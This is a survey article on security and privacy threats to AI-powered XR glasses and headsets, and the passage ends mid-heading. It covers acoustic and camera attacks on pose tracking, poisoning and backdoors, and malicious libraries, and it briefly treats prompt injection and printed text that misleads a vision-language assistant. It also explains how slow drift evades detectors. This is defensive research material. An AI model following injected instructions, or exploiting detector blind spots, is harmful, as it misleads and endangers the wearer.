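# Security and privacy threats to real-time multimodal AI-XR systems

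## How a real-time AI-XR system works

Extended reality (XR) covers virtual reality (VR), which replaces the user's view of the world, and augmented and mixed reality (AR and MR), which add virtual content to it. An AI-XR system is an XR device or service in which artificial intelligence (AI) models interpret sensor data, answer the user or generate content. The device can be a closed headset or a pair of glasses that look nearly ordinary. Both produce sensor streams, which are continuous data from cameras, microphones, motion sensors, depth sensors and eye trackers. Software acts on this data while the wearer is still looking, talking or walking.

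Older XR software used one program to recognise objects in the camera image and another to match speech against a limited set of commands. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey of Large Language Models in Extended Reality* that information got lost between the two. To interpret a request such as "move that object over there", a system must process the words and the scene together. A multimodal model can do this because it takes in several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. A vision-language model (VLM) is a multimodal model that answers in text about images.

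### Devices on sale in late 2026

The newest products are mostly glasses. Meta Glasses start at $299 and have a camera, microphones and speakers but no display. Their assistant runs on Muse Spark, Meta's own multimodal model, and answers questions about what the wearer is looking at. The glasses also offer live translation in 20 languages. The more expensive Meta Ray-Ban Display adds a small screen in the wearer's view and gives walking directions in selected cities. Meta is changing those directions to use landmarks, such as a yellow house ahead, instead of street names, according to *Meta Ray-Ban Display Gets New Features, Online Ordering & International Launch* (Heaney, 2026). The Display also runs web apps by outside developers.

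Google and Samsung are about to enter the market. Their glasses will launch first in the United States and South Korea, according to Gizchina's *Samsung Gemini Glasses Ship Dec 10 From $395* (2026). The glasses run Gemini, Google's multimodal model, and have a 12-megapixel camera, according to *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* (2026), the pre-order announcement by Izadi, Google's head of XR. The first models respond only with speech; a type with a display is to follow. The uses listed in *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall* (Izadi, 2026) include explaining a confusing parking sign, giving directions based on where the wearer is standing and facing, and preparing a coffee order for the wearer to confirm.

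Snap's Specs are AR glasses that anchor virtual objects in the room and need no separate computing unit. TechSpot's *Snap says its $2,195 Specs are AR glasses for the post-smartphone era* (2026) reported pre-orders in June, with shipping expected in the fall. Meta's next VR device is due to go on sale in 2027 and moves the processor and battery into a pocket unit, according to *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses will weigh less than a stick of butter* (Horaczek, 2026).

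### From a question to an arrow

Suppose that a person wearing AR glasses stands in the lobby of a public building and asks where the exit is. A second or more later an arrow appears on the floor, or a voice gives directions. Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Evil Vizier*, reviewed more than 95 papers on XR systems with language models and drew from them a general path that the data follow. Adapted to the exit question, and with sharing added at the end, it looks like this:

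| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, sound, movement | Images, audio, motion readings | Device maker |
| Pose tracking | Images, motion readings | The wearer's pose and a map of the lobby | Device maker |
| Building the query | The spoken question, a camera image, perhaps a location | A request to the model | App developer, with code from library authors |
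| Answering | The request | Text, or data for placing a virtual object | Cloud provider, or whoever supplies a local model |
| Output | The answer and the latest pose | An arrow or spoken directions | App developer and device maker |
| Sharing | Maps, virtual objects, avatar data | The same scene on several devices | Service operator and other users |

Pose is the position and orientation of a head, hand or device in space. If the system didn't track pose, the arrow would move with the wearer's head instead of staying on the floor. Tracking relies mainly on a motion sensor and a camera. *BOXR* (2024), a study of how XR systems schedule their tasks, gives typical rates of 500 readings a second for the motion sensor and 20 a second for the camera. The motion sensor detects quick head turns, but its small errors add up, so the software corrects them by finding the same corners and edges in successive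 camera images. It also uses these landmarks to build a map of the device's surroundings and find the device's pose in it. This process is called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM).

The app now builds the query. Each step is visible in *OpenGlass* (Li and Yao, 2026), an open-source assistant for blind and low-vision users. Its software turns the finished spoken question into text, fetches a single picture from the camera on the glasses, shrinks the picture and combines it with the text. Many apps also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. In a design like this, the model gets one still picture, taken just after the wearer stops talking. If the exit sign is behind the wearer, it is not in the picture, and the model must report that, guess, or use another source such as a floor plan.

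In a typical VLM, an image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these and the text to generate the answer one word or part of a word at a time. Systems run the model in different places. Li and Yao ran it on a laptop near the wearer, while in *ClickAIXR* (2026) it ran on the headset itself, a Magic Leap 2. According to *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google's glasses send encrypted data to the phone or the cloud and are designed to redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. Where the model runs determines who handles the image and also affects the quality of the answer. Across 120 test questions, the laptop model scored 1.33 out of 2 for quality, and the better of two cloud models scored 1.43.

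If the answer is to be spoken, the app sends the text to a speech synthesiser. An arrow takes more work. The app must convert "left, past the desk" into a place on the map, and the device's drawing software must then redraw the arrow for every frame as the wearer moves, using the model's single answer hundreds of times.

The arrow is the only artificial thing in view on glasses with clear lenses. A closed headset shows the world by passthrough video, in which outward-facing cameras film the surroundings and screens in front of the eyes display the footage. *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* (Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual steps. The headset collects a full camera image, corrects its colours and lens distortion, merges in the virtual content, adjusts the picture for the wearer's latest movement and sends it to the screens. The wearer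 therefore sees the lobby, the desk and the real exit sign through software, and a fault in that software can change how any of them appears.

The model may not receive the same view that the wearer sees. *Through Human Eyes and Machine Eyes* (Xiu, 2026) compared a screenshot from a Meta Quest 3 headset with what was visible through its lenses. The screenshot was rectangular and the visible area was roughly elliptical, so the screenshot's corners contained things that only the software received. Xiu was the only observer and used one headset, so the exact boundary will differ for other people, but the difference in shape will probably remain.

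The last stage applies when a friend in the same lobby also wears AR glasses. The two devices use shared state, a common record of maps and virtual objects that lets several users see the same content in the same place. One person's question can then put an arrow on the floor for both. *PRISM-XR* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which groups create virtual objects by talking to a multimodal model. The wearer's device therefore draws data written by other people's devices.

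A friend elsewhere may appear as an avatar, a virtual figure that represents a person or an AI agent. According to Heaney, Meta's planned Hologram avatar starts from a scan of the user's face and about a minute of speech. During a WhatsApp video call, the other person sees a realistic synthetic face. Its expressions come entirely from sound picked up by the microphones on the user's glasses, and no camera films the user's face.

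### Systems that query without being asked

The wearer in the lobby triggered the system by asking a question. Zhang and colleagues call this reactive triggering, and it usually begins with a button or a wake phrase such as "Hey Meta". In a proactive system, the software sends queries in the background, either at intervals or whenever a new object comes into view, so it might label the exit before the wearer asks. Zhang and colleagues' survey lists 17 reactive systems and 7 proactive ones. Google's coffee order counts as reactive here because the wearer requests it, even though the work runs in the background.

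For security, proactive and reactive systems differ mainly in when they send queries and who knows about them. A proactive system sends out camera images at moments the wearer did not choose and may not notice. It also gives an attacker more queries to interfere with, although Zhang and colleagues observe that outsiders will struggle to tell when they happen. A reactive system sends fewer queries, but its software often notifies other code on the device about them.

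### Eleven milliseconds against several seconds

"Real time" means that a result arrives soon enough for its purpose, and the time allowed varies widely between tasks on the same pair of glasses. A display that shows 90 frames a second has about 11 milliseconds for each frame. The table compares published delays with that interval.

| Task | Delay | Frames at 90 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Head movement to display, Specs (Snap) | 7 ms | Less than 1 |
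| Movement to display, current headsets (Penner and colleagues) | 12–60 ms | 1 to 5 |
| One user's handling of a virtual object reaches another (*PRISM-XR*) | 15.5 ms | 1 to 2 |
| Question to first sound, model on a nearby laptop (Li and Yao) | 0.99 s | 89 |
| Question to first sound, two cloud models (Li and Yao) | 2.1 s and 4.9 s | 186 and 443 |
| One-line answer, model on the headset (*ClickAIXR*) | 5.4 s | About 490 |
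| Spoken request to virtual object (*PRISM-XR*) | 7.7 s | About 700 |

A headset can have a delay of 60 milliseconds and still show a new frame every 11 milliseconds, because it starts work on new frames before earlier ones are finished. It hides part of the delay by predicting where the head will be and shifting the finished picture just before displaying it. People can still notice the remaining delay. Penner and colleagues built a passthrough headset with a delay of only 2 milliseconds, added delay on purpose and had 30 people catch balls while wearing it. The participants preferred delays of 2 and 14 milliseconds to 23 and 29. Delay is also why devices track pose themselves. In *Co-Located VR with Hybrid SLAM-based HMD Tracking and Motion Capture Synchronization* (2025), pose data from an external camera system lagged by about 70 milliseconds, so the design kept continuous tracking on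 the headset.

The times for model answers depend heavily on the set-up. Li and Yao reached the slower cloud model through a virtual private network, which added delay, and both cloud models are now old. The connection can add more delay than the model. In *Progressive Semantic Communication for Efficient Edge-Cloud Vision-Language Models* (2026), sending one uncompressed picture over a slow link of one megabit a second took 8.8 seconds, about 94% of the total, while the server took half a second to compute the answer. Ordinary image compression would remove most of that wait. Better routing also helps, though less. *JOVE ICE* (2026) is a design that classifies what the user wants before dividing requests from AI glasses among the device, nearby computers and the cloud. On two sets of visual questions, this cut the time to a full answer by 7% and 10.5% compared with a fixed route. Even the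 laptop's answer takes at least 90 times as long as a single frame, and none of these savings comes close to closing that gap.

The fast loops cannot wait for slow checks. If a headset sent each frame to a large model for approval before showing it, the view would freeze for a second or longer, and even ten extra milliseconds could raise a good passthrough display's latency from a level people like to one they dislike. A check inside the drawing loop therefore has to be small and local. A more thorough check can run alongside the loop on a sample of the frames, but the wearer may then follow a false arrow for several steps before the warning comes. The path that carries the answer can tolerate more delay, because someone who already waits two seconds for directions will hardly notice another fifth of a second spent on checking them.

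### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security engineers use three goals to describe what they want to protect, and the exit question involves all three. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the result without authority. An attacker violates it by shifting the device's estimate of its pose, tampering with the answer or moving the arrow, any of which can send the wearer down the wrong corridor. A wrong arrow does not prove an attack. In the tests by Li and Yao, the laptop model gave confident false readings for 9 of 24 signs with no attacker present. An experiment on attacks therefore needs to report how often the system fails without one.

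Availability means that the system works when the wearer needs it. Correct directions are useless if they arrive after a fire alarm has emptied the building. The system may also fail to answer the wearer's question at all. Zhang and colleagues describe another case, in which an invisible virtual wall stops the wearer from using the controls.

Confidentiality means that only authorized people and programs can access the data. The exit question alone reveals little, but the picture sent with it may show bystanders or a document on the reception desk, and the map shows the building's layout. All this can leak while the arrow still points the right way, so the wearer gets no sign that anything is wrong.

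Whether a system meets these goals depends on the attacker. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and which parts of the system are trusted. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker writes a software library that looks useful, and that an app developer includes it without knowing what else it does. Many XR apps run on game engines such as Unity, which let libraries share access to the displayed scene. The attacker's code can therefore change virtual objects around the wearer and call the app's public functions. It cannot call private functions, break into the cloud server or stop a query once the app has sent it.

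A stranger who hangs a false exit sign in the lobby requires a different threat model from a malicious library, because the stranger can change what the camera films but runs no code on the glasses. Protecting against both attacks requires vetting libraries and having a guard remove false signs, since neither defense stops the other attack.

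## How attacks on these systems are classified

A useful taxonomy would separate attacks such as a false exit sign and a malicious library, because they call for different defences. Researchers have published several taxonomies for XR. Some sort attacks by when the attacker interferes or which part of the system is affected, and others by what happens to the wearer.

### Attacks on training and attacks on use

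Qayyum, Butt and colleagues (2022) drew up one of the earliest schemes centred on AI in *Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence-Extended Reality (AI-XR) for Metaverses*. They divided the metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds, into seven layers. The top layer, experience, holds the games, meetings and shops that people visit. The discovery layer covers the advertising and recommendations that lead people there, and the creator layer covers the tools for building such places. Spatial mapping connects the physical and digital worlds and includes object and speech recognition. Decentralization spreads control over many computers, the human interface layer covers headsets and other wearables, and infrastructure supplies the networks and data centres.

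AI models work in almost every layer, and many of the same weaknesses recur across layers. A defender who knows which layer is under attack can therefore identify the service at risk but learns little about how the attack works. To distinguish how attacks work, Qayyum and colleagues divide them by timing. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes part of the training data, typically about 1% of the samples, so that the model learns something wrong. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to the trained model.

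Under this division, whoever trains the model must look for poisoned data, and whoever runs it must cope with altered inputs. Backdoor attacks involve both stages. The attacker plants a hidden rule during training, and the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input, so tests with ordinary inputs will not reveal the backdoor.

Several real cases fit the division by timing badly. Qayyum and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input with imperceptible noise added, but a printed sign that misleads a VLM may be legible. *That Doesn't Go There* (2023) describes attacks that write false data into the shared state of three AR frameworks. The paper also uses the word "poison" for this, although the false data go into a record that other devices read and no training is involved. A malicious library that replaces a correct answer with a false one doesn't need to make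 the model err. Qayyum and colleagues mention an attack that steers people's movements in VR, but they discuss it briefly and separately from the division by timing.

### Sorting by system and by outcome

Zhang and colleagues start from system design, sorting XR systems with language models by four properties that affect what an attacker can do. The inputs determine what an attacker could falsify. The architecture is either a single language model or several in sequence, where one corrupted result can cause errors in every later step. The trigger affects how easily an attacker can time their interference. The output, which may be speech, a visual overlay or program code, is what the attacker wants to corrupt. Their table lists 10 systems with a single language model and 15 with several.

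They then sort attacks by five outcomes for the user:

- **Denial of service:** the user gets no answer or cannot use the controls.
- **Confusion:** the user gets false, irrelevant or meaningless information, including unwanted advertising.
- **Safety:** a missing or blocked warning puts the user in danger.
- **Data exfiltration:** sensor readings, location or other private data leave the system.
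- **Escalation of scope:** code written by the model adds or deletes virtual objects without authority.

Some systems in the survey are hard to classify. XR-Objects, a Google prototype that attaches menus to real things, appears under "single LLM" in one table and "multiple LLMs" in another, probably because it combines a language model with other kinds of model, such as an object detector. The outcome categories also overlap. Zhang and colleagues give blocked allergy warnings as an example of a safety outcome, but they label one of their own attacks, which hid allergy information, as confusion, so a count of dangerous attacks based on the labels would leave it out.

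Classifying attacks by outcome is useful for judging how much an attack matters, but less useful for choosing a defence, because the same outcome, such as confusion, can come from a sticker on a package as easily as from hostile code.

### Sorting by the place of the attack

*Beyond the Headset* (Anjum and Mahmud, 2026) reviews 65 works on XR attacks and defences that could apply to healthcare. It assigns each attack to a user, device, network or cloud layer and grades the access and skill required. Low access means the attacker needs no login, medium means a valid account, and high means administrator rights or a way past biometric checks. Fewer than 15% of the works involve high requirements, which is worrying, although researchers may be more likely to publish attacks they can carry out with modest means.

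Some of the placements are hard to defend because "layer" can mean where the attacker acts, where the flaw lies or where the data originate. In one attack, the attacker works out what people type by watching their avatars' hands. In another, AvatarHunter, the attacker recognises people by how their avatars move. Both require only watching an avatar, but the typing attack is in the device layer and AvatarHunter is in the user layer. Anjum and Mahmud discuss interference with a headset's infrared tracking signals under the network layer, although the headset uses those signals to find its position. An attack that depends on a malicious app running on the headset is in the cloud layer.

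Anjum and Mahmud also propose a score for ranking risks in healthcare. An assessor rates six factors from 1 to 10 and combines them:

Risk = 0.15L + 0.15V + 0.10A + 0.30S + 0.20P + 0.10(10 − C)

L is the likelihood of an attack, V the known vulnerabilities and A the exposure of sensors and connections. S is the harm to safety, P the harm to privacy and C the strength of existing controls. If one attack scores 10 for safety and 1 for privacy, and another scores the reverse, these two factors add 3.2 points to the first attack's total and 2.3 to the second's. The difference arises only because safety has a larger weight than privacy. Anjum and Mahmud describe the weights as initial estimates that experts still need to calibrate.

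An older scheme classifies attacks by the role of the device. In *Augmenting Security and Privacy in the Virtual Realm*, Cayir, Acar and colleagues (2024) selected 41 papers with practical tests from 319 and separated attacks on XR devices from attacks that use them. The first group includes stealing a headset user's password, and the second includes using an AR display to imitate another person's typing rhythm. The scheme therefore covers attacks by the wearer, which are easy to overlook when the goal is to protect wearers.

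Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Protection*, used seven categories in interviews with 23 professional XR developers:

- shoulder surfing, or recording people without consent;
- side channels, which reveal secrets through data collected for another purpose;
- false inputs;
- social attacks, such as harassment;
- malicious content;
- manipulation of perception;
- physical discomfort.

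Some of these categories name a method and others an effect, so a single attack can belong to several. The list was still useful because, before seeing it, the developers recalled an average of only 0.9 of its seven categories, and six knew of no XR-specific attack. Cai and colleagues also showed them nine types of sensitive data. The average number of these types that developers said their own apps collected rose from 2.1 beforehand to 4.8 afterwards. The developers reported this themselves and nobody inspected the apps, but an imperfect checklist evidently reminded them of things they had overlooked.

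### Gaps in general security frameworks

Companies often organise their security around general frameworks such as ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Cybersecurity Governance Gaps in Extended Reality (XR) Systems* (June 2026), Syafiq, Firdaus and colleagues compared these two frameworks with XR threats drawn from 26 sources. They found six weak areas and condensed them into three gaps.

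One gap concerns biometric streams, such as continuous records of eye movement and gait. According to Syafiq and colleagues, the frameworks deal mainly with stored or transmitted data and give little detail on live sensor data. A leak of biometric data is also harder to repair than a leaked password, because people cannot change the way they walk. Another gap concerns avatars. The frameworks' access controls rely mostly on credentials, which do not show whether the person who logged in is still controlling the avatar.

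The remaining gap is incident response. Ordinary plans focus on containing the breach and restoring the computers, but an XR system has to return to a safe state before anyone investigates, because a person in a headset may be about to walk into a wall. Syafiq and colleagues propose a toolkit that includes encrypted sensor streams, continuous checks on avatars and automatic containment, but have not tested it.

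The comparison lacks detail. Their table of weaknesses names no individual control from either framework, and they give no ratings for the severity, likelihood and impact that they use as criteria. Both frameworks are also general by design and require a company to assess its own risks, so a company that follows one might still protect avatars even though the framework lacks detailed advice on them. The gap in incident response has the best outside support, because Anjum and Mahmud found that almost all the defences in their review try to prevent attacks and hardly any detect an attack or help with recovery.

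### What each threat model trusts

The threat model matters because the taxonomies leave out much of what a defender needs to know about the attacker. Zhang and colleagues, for example, consider a malicious library, while three other works start from quite different assumptions. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study text in the surroundings that misleads the VLM in smart glasses. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test whether models notice virtual signs and labels that contradict each other. In *Towards Privacy-preserving Photorealistic Self-avatars in Mixed Reality*, Wilson, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2025) alter realistic avatars so that strangers cannot use them to identify or impersonate the user.

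| Work | What the attacker controls | What the defender trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A library inside the app | The cloud server and the app's private functions |
| Li and colleagues | Text that the camera can see | The glasses, their software and the model itself |
| Xiu and colleagues | One app with ordinary permissions | Sensors, operating system, cloud services and the software that merges all apps into one picture |
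| Wilson and colleagues | An app, a server or another user's device | The user's own device |

The attacker in *Devil in the Lens* knows the least. They cannot see the wearer's question or the model's internals, and can only guess from the setting what people are likely to ask. For instance, someone near an exit sign may well ask for directions.

These types of attacker overlap more than the table suggests. *Is It Real?* (2026) assumes a compromised app that can place any virtual object in the scene, and names malicious development kits as one way to compromise it, so a hostile library can turn an app hostile. Zhang and colleagues call their threat model unified, but one of their four demonstrations used stickers and messages on screens, which need no library.

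A successful test shows only that a defence works under these assumptions. Xiu and colleagues assume that the operating system keeps apps apart, so a hostile app cannot rewrite the arrow drawn by a navigation app. That separation gives no protection if the hostile code is a library inside the navigation app. One defence in *Devil in the Lens* covers suspicious text in the camera image before the model processes it, but cannot stop a library from drawing a false arrow after the model has answered correctly. Wilson and colleagues' altered avatars protect a user's face from servers and strangers, but an attacker who has taken over the user's headset can get the original sensor images.

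A defense against one type of attack may also work against another. For example, a filter for printed text might catch virtual text that a malicious library adds to the picture, but someone would have to test this because virtual text can look quite different from print. Attack success rates, which measure the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, are also specific to the type of attack tested. A rate measured with printed signs does not estimate the risk from a malicious app.

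Developers also make assumptions about trust, often without stating them. Ten of the 23 developers interviewed by Cai and colleagues believed that if an app had no network functions, its data needed no further protection. They were in effect trusting all the other code on the device, including the libraries that Zhang and colleagues treat as the threat.

### Attack classes, harms and defences

Sorting first by what the attacker corrupts or obtains, and then by the attacker's position, avoids most of these problems. The main classes are:

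- **Sensor and map attacks** give a device false signals or false shared data, so that it misjudges its pose or surroundings.
- **Adversarial examples** are inputs altered, often slightly, so that a model gets them wrong.
- **Data poisoning** is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves.
- **Prompt injection** is placing instructions in data that a model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user.
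- **Display attacks** add, change or hide virtual content to mislead or obstruct the user.
- **Avatar impersonation** is the use of someone's appearance, voice or movements to pass as that person.
- **Inference attacks** work out private facts from data that the attacker can observe or collect.

The same technique can be an attack or a defence, depending on who controls it. *A defensive model and implementation baseline for the metaverse and extended reality systems* (Qamar et al., 2025) lists avatar cloning as a privacy feature, because copies can disguise the real user from stalkers. If a stranger makes the copy, it may be impersonation. The last column of the table lists the defences that researchers commonly propose, whether or not they have been shown to work well.

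| Target | Attacker's position | Harm | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor streams | Near the device, or in the same shared session | Wrong pose, lost tracking, misplaced virtual objects | Checks on sensor readings and on changes to shared maps |
| Models | Able to alter training data, the scene or the request | Wrong labels, unsafe or biased answers, refusals | Vetted training data, robust training, filters for suspicious text |
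| Displayed content | In an app or library on the device | False directions, hidden warnings, blocked controls | Limits on what apps can draw, monitoring of the final picture |
| Avatars | A fellow user, app or server with a copy of someone's features | Fraud or abuse in that person's name | Identity checks throughout the session, signed avatar actions |
| Personal data | An app, service operator, fellow user or nearby observer | Identification, stolen passwords, exposure of health or of bystanders | Collecting less, processing on the device, adding random noise before sharing |

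## False sensor readings and false shared maps

A headset can draw an arrow in the wrong place even if all its software works as designed. If the motion sensor registers movement that never happened, the software places the arrow for a position the wearer isn't in. False data from another user can have the same effect when two devices share a map. The attacker doesn't need to run code on the victim's headset in either case.

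### How a headset estimates its pose

The motion sensor is an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains an accelerometer and a gyroscope. The accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, and the gyroscope measures how fast the device is turning. Neither measures position, so the software adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get position, and errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error b produces a velocity error of bt after t seconds and a position error of ½bt². If b is 0.1 m/s², about 1% of gravity, the estimate is 5 cm off after one second, 45 cm off after three and 5 m off after ten.

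Gyroscope errors also cause position errors. The accelerometer senses gravity as well as movement, so the software must know which way is down before it can subtract gravity. If it is wrong by one degree, it treats about 0.17 m/s² of gravity as sideways acceleration. After three seconds, this produces a position error of 77 cm.

Cameras keep these errors small. Saha and Absur (2026), in *Understanding Sensor Vulnerabilities in Industrial XR Tracking*, note that industrial XR systems rely on visual-inertial odometry, which means estimating movement from camera images and an IMU together. A common way to combine the two is a Kalman filter. It predicts the pose from the motion readings and corrects the prediction whenever a camera measurement arrives:

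new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

In symbols, the new estimate is x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(z − h(x̂⁻)), where x̂⁻ is the predicted pose, z is the camera measurement, h(x̂⁻) is the measurement the camera should produce if the prediction is right, and K is the gain. If the filter predicts a position of 2.00 m along a corridor, the camera indicates 2.10 m and the gain is 0.3, the new estimate is 2.03 m.

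The gain determines how much weight the filter gives the camera. For a single directly measured quantity, K = P/(P + R), where P is the expected variance of the prediction and R is that of the measurement. A blurred image should raise R, which lowers the gain and makes the filter rely more on the IMU.

If a headset corrects its position with 20 camera images a second, and each correction also fixes its velocity estimate, an acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² adds only about an eighth of a millimetre between images. Real headsets do somewhat worse because cameras also have errors. In robot tests of the Meta Quest 2 and Quest Pro, *How Accurate is the Positioning in VR?* (2024) found typical errors of roughly 3 to 5 mm and peaks of about a centimetre, which are a useful baseline for judging the attacks.

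### Sound that disturbs the motion sensor

An accelerometer on a chip contains a tiny mass on springs. Sound of the right pitch shakes the mass, and the sensor registers the shaking as movement of the device. The electronics read the sensor only at intervals, so a rapid vibration can look like a slowly changing or even constant push, much as a spinning wheel can seem to stand still on film.

Researchers had already used this effect against drones and phones. *Siren Song* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether it can also change what an XR headset displays. The paper assumes an attacker who can play sound near the headset and has studied another unit of the same model, but cannot touch the victim's device or its software.

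They first tested ORB-SLAM3, an open-source tracking program, on a ten-second recording of a person walking about four metres. They added false acceleration to the motion readings and left the camera images unchanged. A constant error of 2.1 m/s² put the final position 1.1 m off, and 4.1 m/s² put it 1.8 m off. By the formula above, the smaller error would have grown to about 105 m without a camera. Using the camera images removed about 99% of that error, but the remaining metre is still enough to point someone at the wrong door. When Huang and colleagues used errors modelled on readings from a real headset, the deviation was at most about half a metre before tracking failed.

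Tracking failed when the motion readings and the images disagreed too strongly. ORB-SLAM3 then restarted its map and placed the device back at its starting point, which Huang and colleagues call "snapback". They repeated the test on ILLIXR, an open research system for XR, whose tracking program does not restart in this way. There, the estimated position drifted without limit and the virtual objects flew out of view, in some runs well after the false readings had stopped. Much of what the wearer sees therefore depends on how the program recovers from lost tracking.

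Huang and colleagues next tested two commercial headsets. The sensors in Microsoft's HoloLens 2 responded clearly to sound, but those in the Meta Quest 3 did not. With the HoloLens mounted on a remote-controlled car, snapback occurred in more than 90% of trials while the car was driving. It did not occur when the headset stood still, possibly because the software could then filter out the false readings as noise. Virtual objects sometimes also drifted by a few tens of centimetres.

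These faults caused harm in four demonstration apps. In a racing game, the player's car jumped back to the start. A virtual keyboard moved up and down, which could make the user hit the wrong keys. A virtual wall that the wearer should have walked past stayed in front of the display and hid a notice board. In the last demonstration, the wearer was the attacker and used snapback to carry a virtual bomb into another user's private zone.

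No person wore the headset in these tests, so the effects on users are inferred from what the display showed. The speaker was very close to the headset, and the attack failed at low volume. The sound was audible, though rock music largely hid it without stopping the effect. Huang and colleagues could not steer the estimated position at will, and they produced no visible effect on the HoloLens through its gyroscope.

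*False Reality* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did test people, using two Quest 2 headsets with different software versions, a PICO 4 Pro, a Quest 3 and a Google Cardboard. Sound disturbed position tracking in 68 of 80 trials on the first four headsets, including 15 of 20 on the Quest 3. That seems to contradict *Siren Song*, but the two teams used different equipment, and a headset that resists one sound source may not resist another.

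A VR headset stores a safety boundary in its own map and warns wearers who get close to it. A wrong position estimate endangers them because the boundary moves with the virtual room and the warning comes too late. In 15 walks across a flat, empty floor, people went an average of 60 cm past the real boundary, more than a hundred times the usual positioning error.

Jiang and colleagues separately tested whether wearers would notice the virtual room moving too slowly for their steps. They slowed the room with software instead of sound. At 80% of the correct speed, only one of ten experienced VR users reported a problem, although the researchers had asked all of them to report anything odd.

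Other parts of the equipment were also vulnerable. Sound aimed at a hand controller displaced a robot arm that the wearer was operating remotely by an average of 63 cm in 15 trials. A magnetic field made the picture shake by disturbing the sensor that tracks the spacing of a headset's two displays. Fifteen people rated their dizziness at an average of 1.67 on a scale from 0 to 3. Jiang and colleagues give no rating from the same people without the attack, so ordinary discomfort from the headset may account for part of that score. They informed the manufacturers but had received no reply when they submitted the paper.

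### Attacks through the camera

If the attacker misleads the camera, the filter uses bad camera measurements to correct good motion readings. The recent evidence for this is less direct because it comes from recorded data rather than headsets in use. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) targeted the neural network that picks out landmarks in the images and found that a SLAM system built on it was vulnerable. The attack was black-box, meaning it did not require knowledge of the network's internals.

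Ordinary conditions can do similar damage. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) tests tracking programs against fog, low light, dirty lenses, motion blur and missing frames, any of which can make a program lose track of its position completely. It searches for the severity at which a program starts to fail. That threshold is more useful to a defender than a single average, because an attacker who can dim the lights only needs to reach it. A headset's IMU may bridge a short camera failure, but not for many seconds, by the arithmetic above.

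In *Stealthy and Practical Multi-modal Attacks on Mixed Reality Tracking*, Chandio, Bashir and Anwar consider an attacker who disturbs the images and the motion readings together. Some tracking programs respond to an attack on one sensor by giving more weight to the other, which works only while the other is still reliable. If the attacker changes both in compatible ways, the result can resemble a small calibration fault or two clocks slightly out of sync, which the program tolerates.

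Chandio and colleagues assume that the attacker has a malicious app on the headset and can interfere with its video data, in addition to playing sound nearby. Huang and colleagues point out that Chandio's team tested the attack on recorded datasets and assumed that the acoustic part would work. The results are good evidence that combining sensors has a weakness, but weaker evidence that anyone could exploit it on a busy street.

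### Comparing sensors and shielding them

A Kalman filter already calculates the gap between measurement and prediction, so the simplest detector raises an alarm when the gap is too large to be noise. It divides the squared gap by its expected variance S and compares the result with a threshold:

(z − h(x̂⁻))² / S > threshold

A lower threshold detects smaller attacks but causes more false alarms. If normal gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a 3 cm threshold causes a false alarm in 0.27% of checks. At 20 checks a second, that is about one every 19 seconds. Raising the threshold to 5 cm reduces false alarms to about one a day, but lets an attacker create gaps up to 2 cm larger on every check without being detected. Requiring several large gaps in a row also reduces false alarms, but slows the response.

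Slow drift can get past any such limit. If the filter follows the drifting sensor, each small error enters its estimate, and the next reading is compared with an estimate that is already wrong. When the error grows by 1 mm per image, the gap between reading and estimate stays well below a 3 cm limit, yet the total error reaches 1.2 m after a minute. A detector can add up the gaps over time and look for a consistent bias in one direction, but it will also react to a badly calibrated camera and will miss a joint attack that leaves no gap between the sensors.

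Jiang and colleagues propose a trained classifier that would look for two signs of tampering: the regular waveform that sound leaves in motion readings, and head rotation that doesn't match the movement in the camera image. They did not test the classifier, but they did build a vibrating module, costing about $1, that lets the wearer feel what the motion sensor registers. The vibration strength is V = V_max(1 − e^(−|v|)), where v is the measured speed along one axis. A wearer who feels strong vibration while standing still can tell that something is wrong.

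Five volunteers tried it. Their average score for noticing the attack rose from 1.8 to 3.2 on a four-point scale, while immersion fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.6. But a score of 3 means the wearer noticed within a minute, and someone walking can hit a wall in a few seconds. The formula also produces little vibration at low speeds, so slow drift remains hard to feel.

Better hardware would stop false motion readings at the source. Huang and colleagues suggest filters that remove the disruptive vibrations before the signal is amplified, and amplifiers that can handle strong signals without distortion. They also suggest reading the sensor at irregular intervals, so that a vibration no longer looks like a steady push, though the tracking program would need changes to handle such readings. They tested none of these measures. A solid casing may also help, and they suspect that it protected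 the Quest 3 in their experiment, but the results in *False Reality* are a reason not to rely on it. Shielding against sound does not stop attacks that mislead the camera, and owners cannot easily add it to headsets they already own.

A headset that detects an attack still has an unreliable pose estimate. Restarting the map, as ORB-SLAM3 does, made the virtual wall follow the wearer. It would probably be safer to hide the virtual content, show the real room and wait until the cameras recognise known landmarks. Checks on the final picture, which a later section covers, could provide a second defence.

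### How users read and write a shared map

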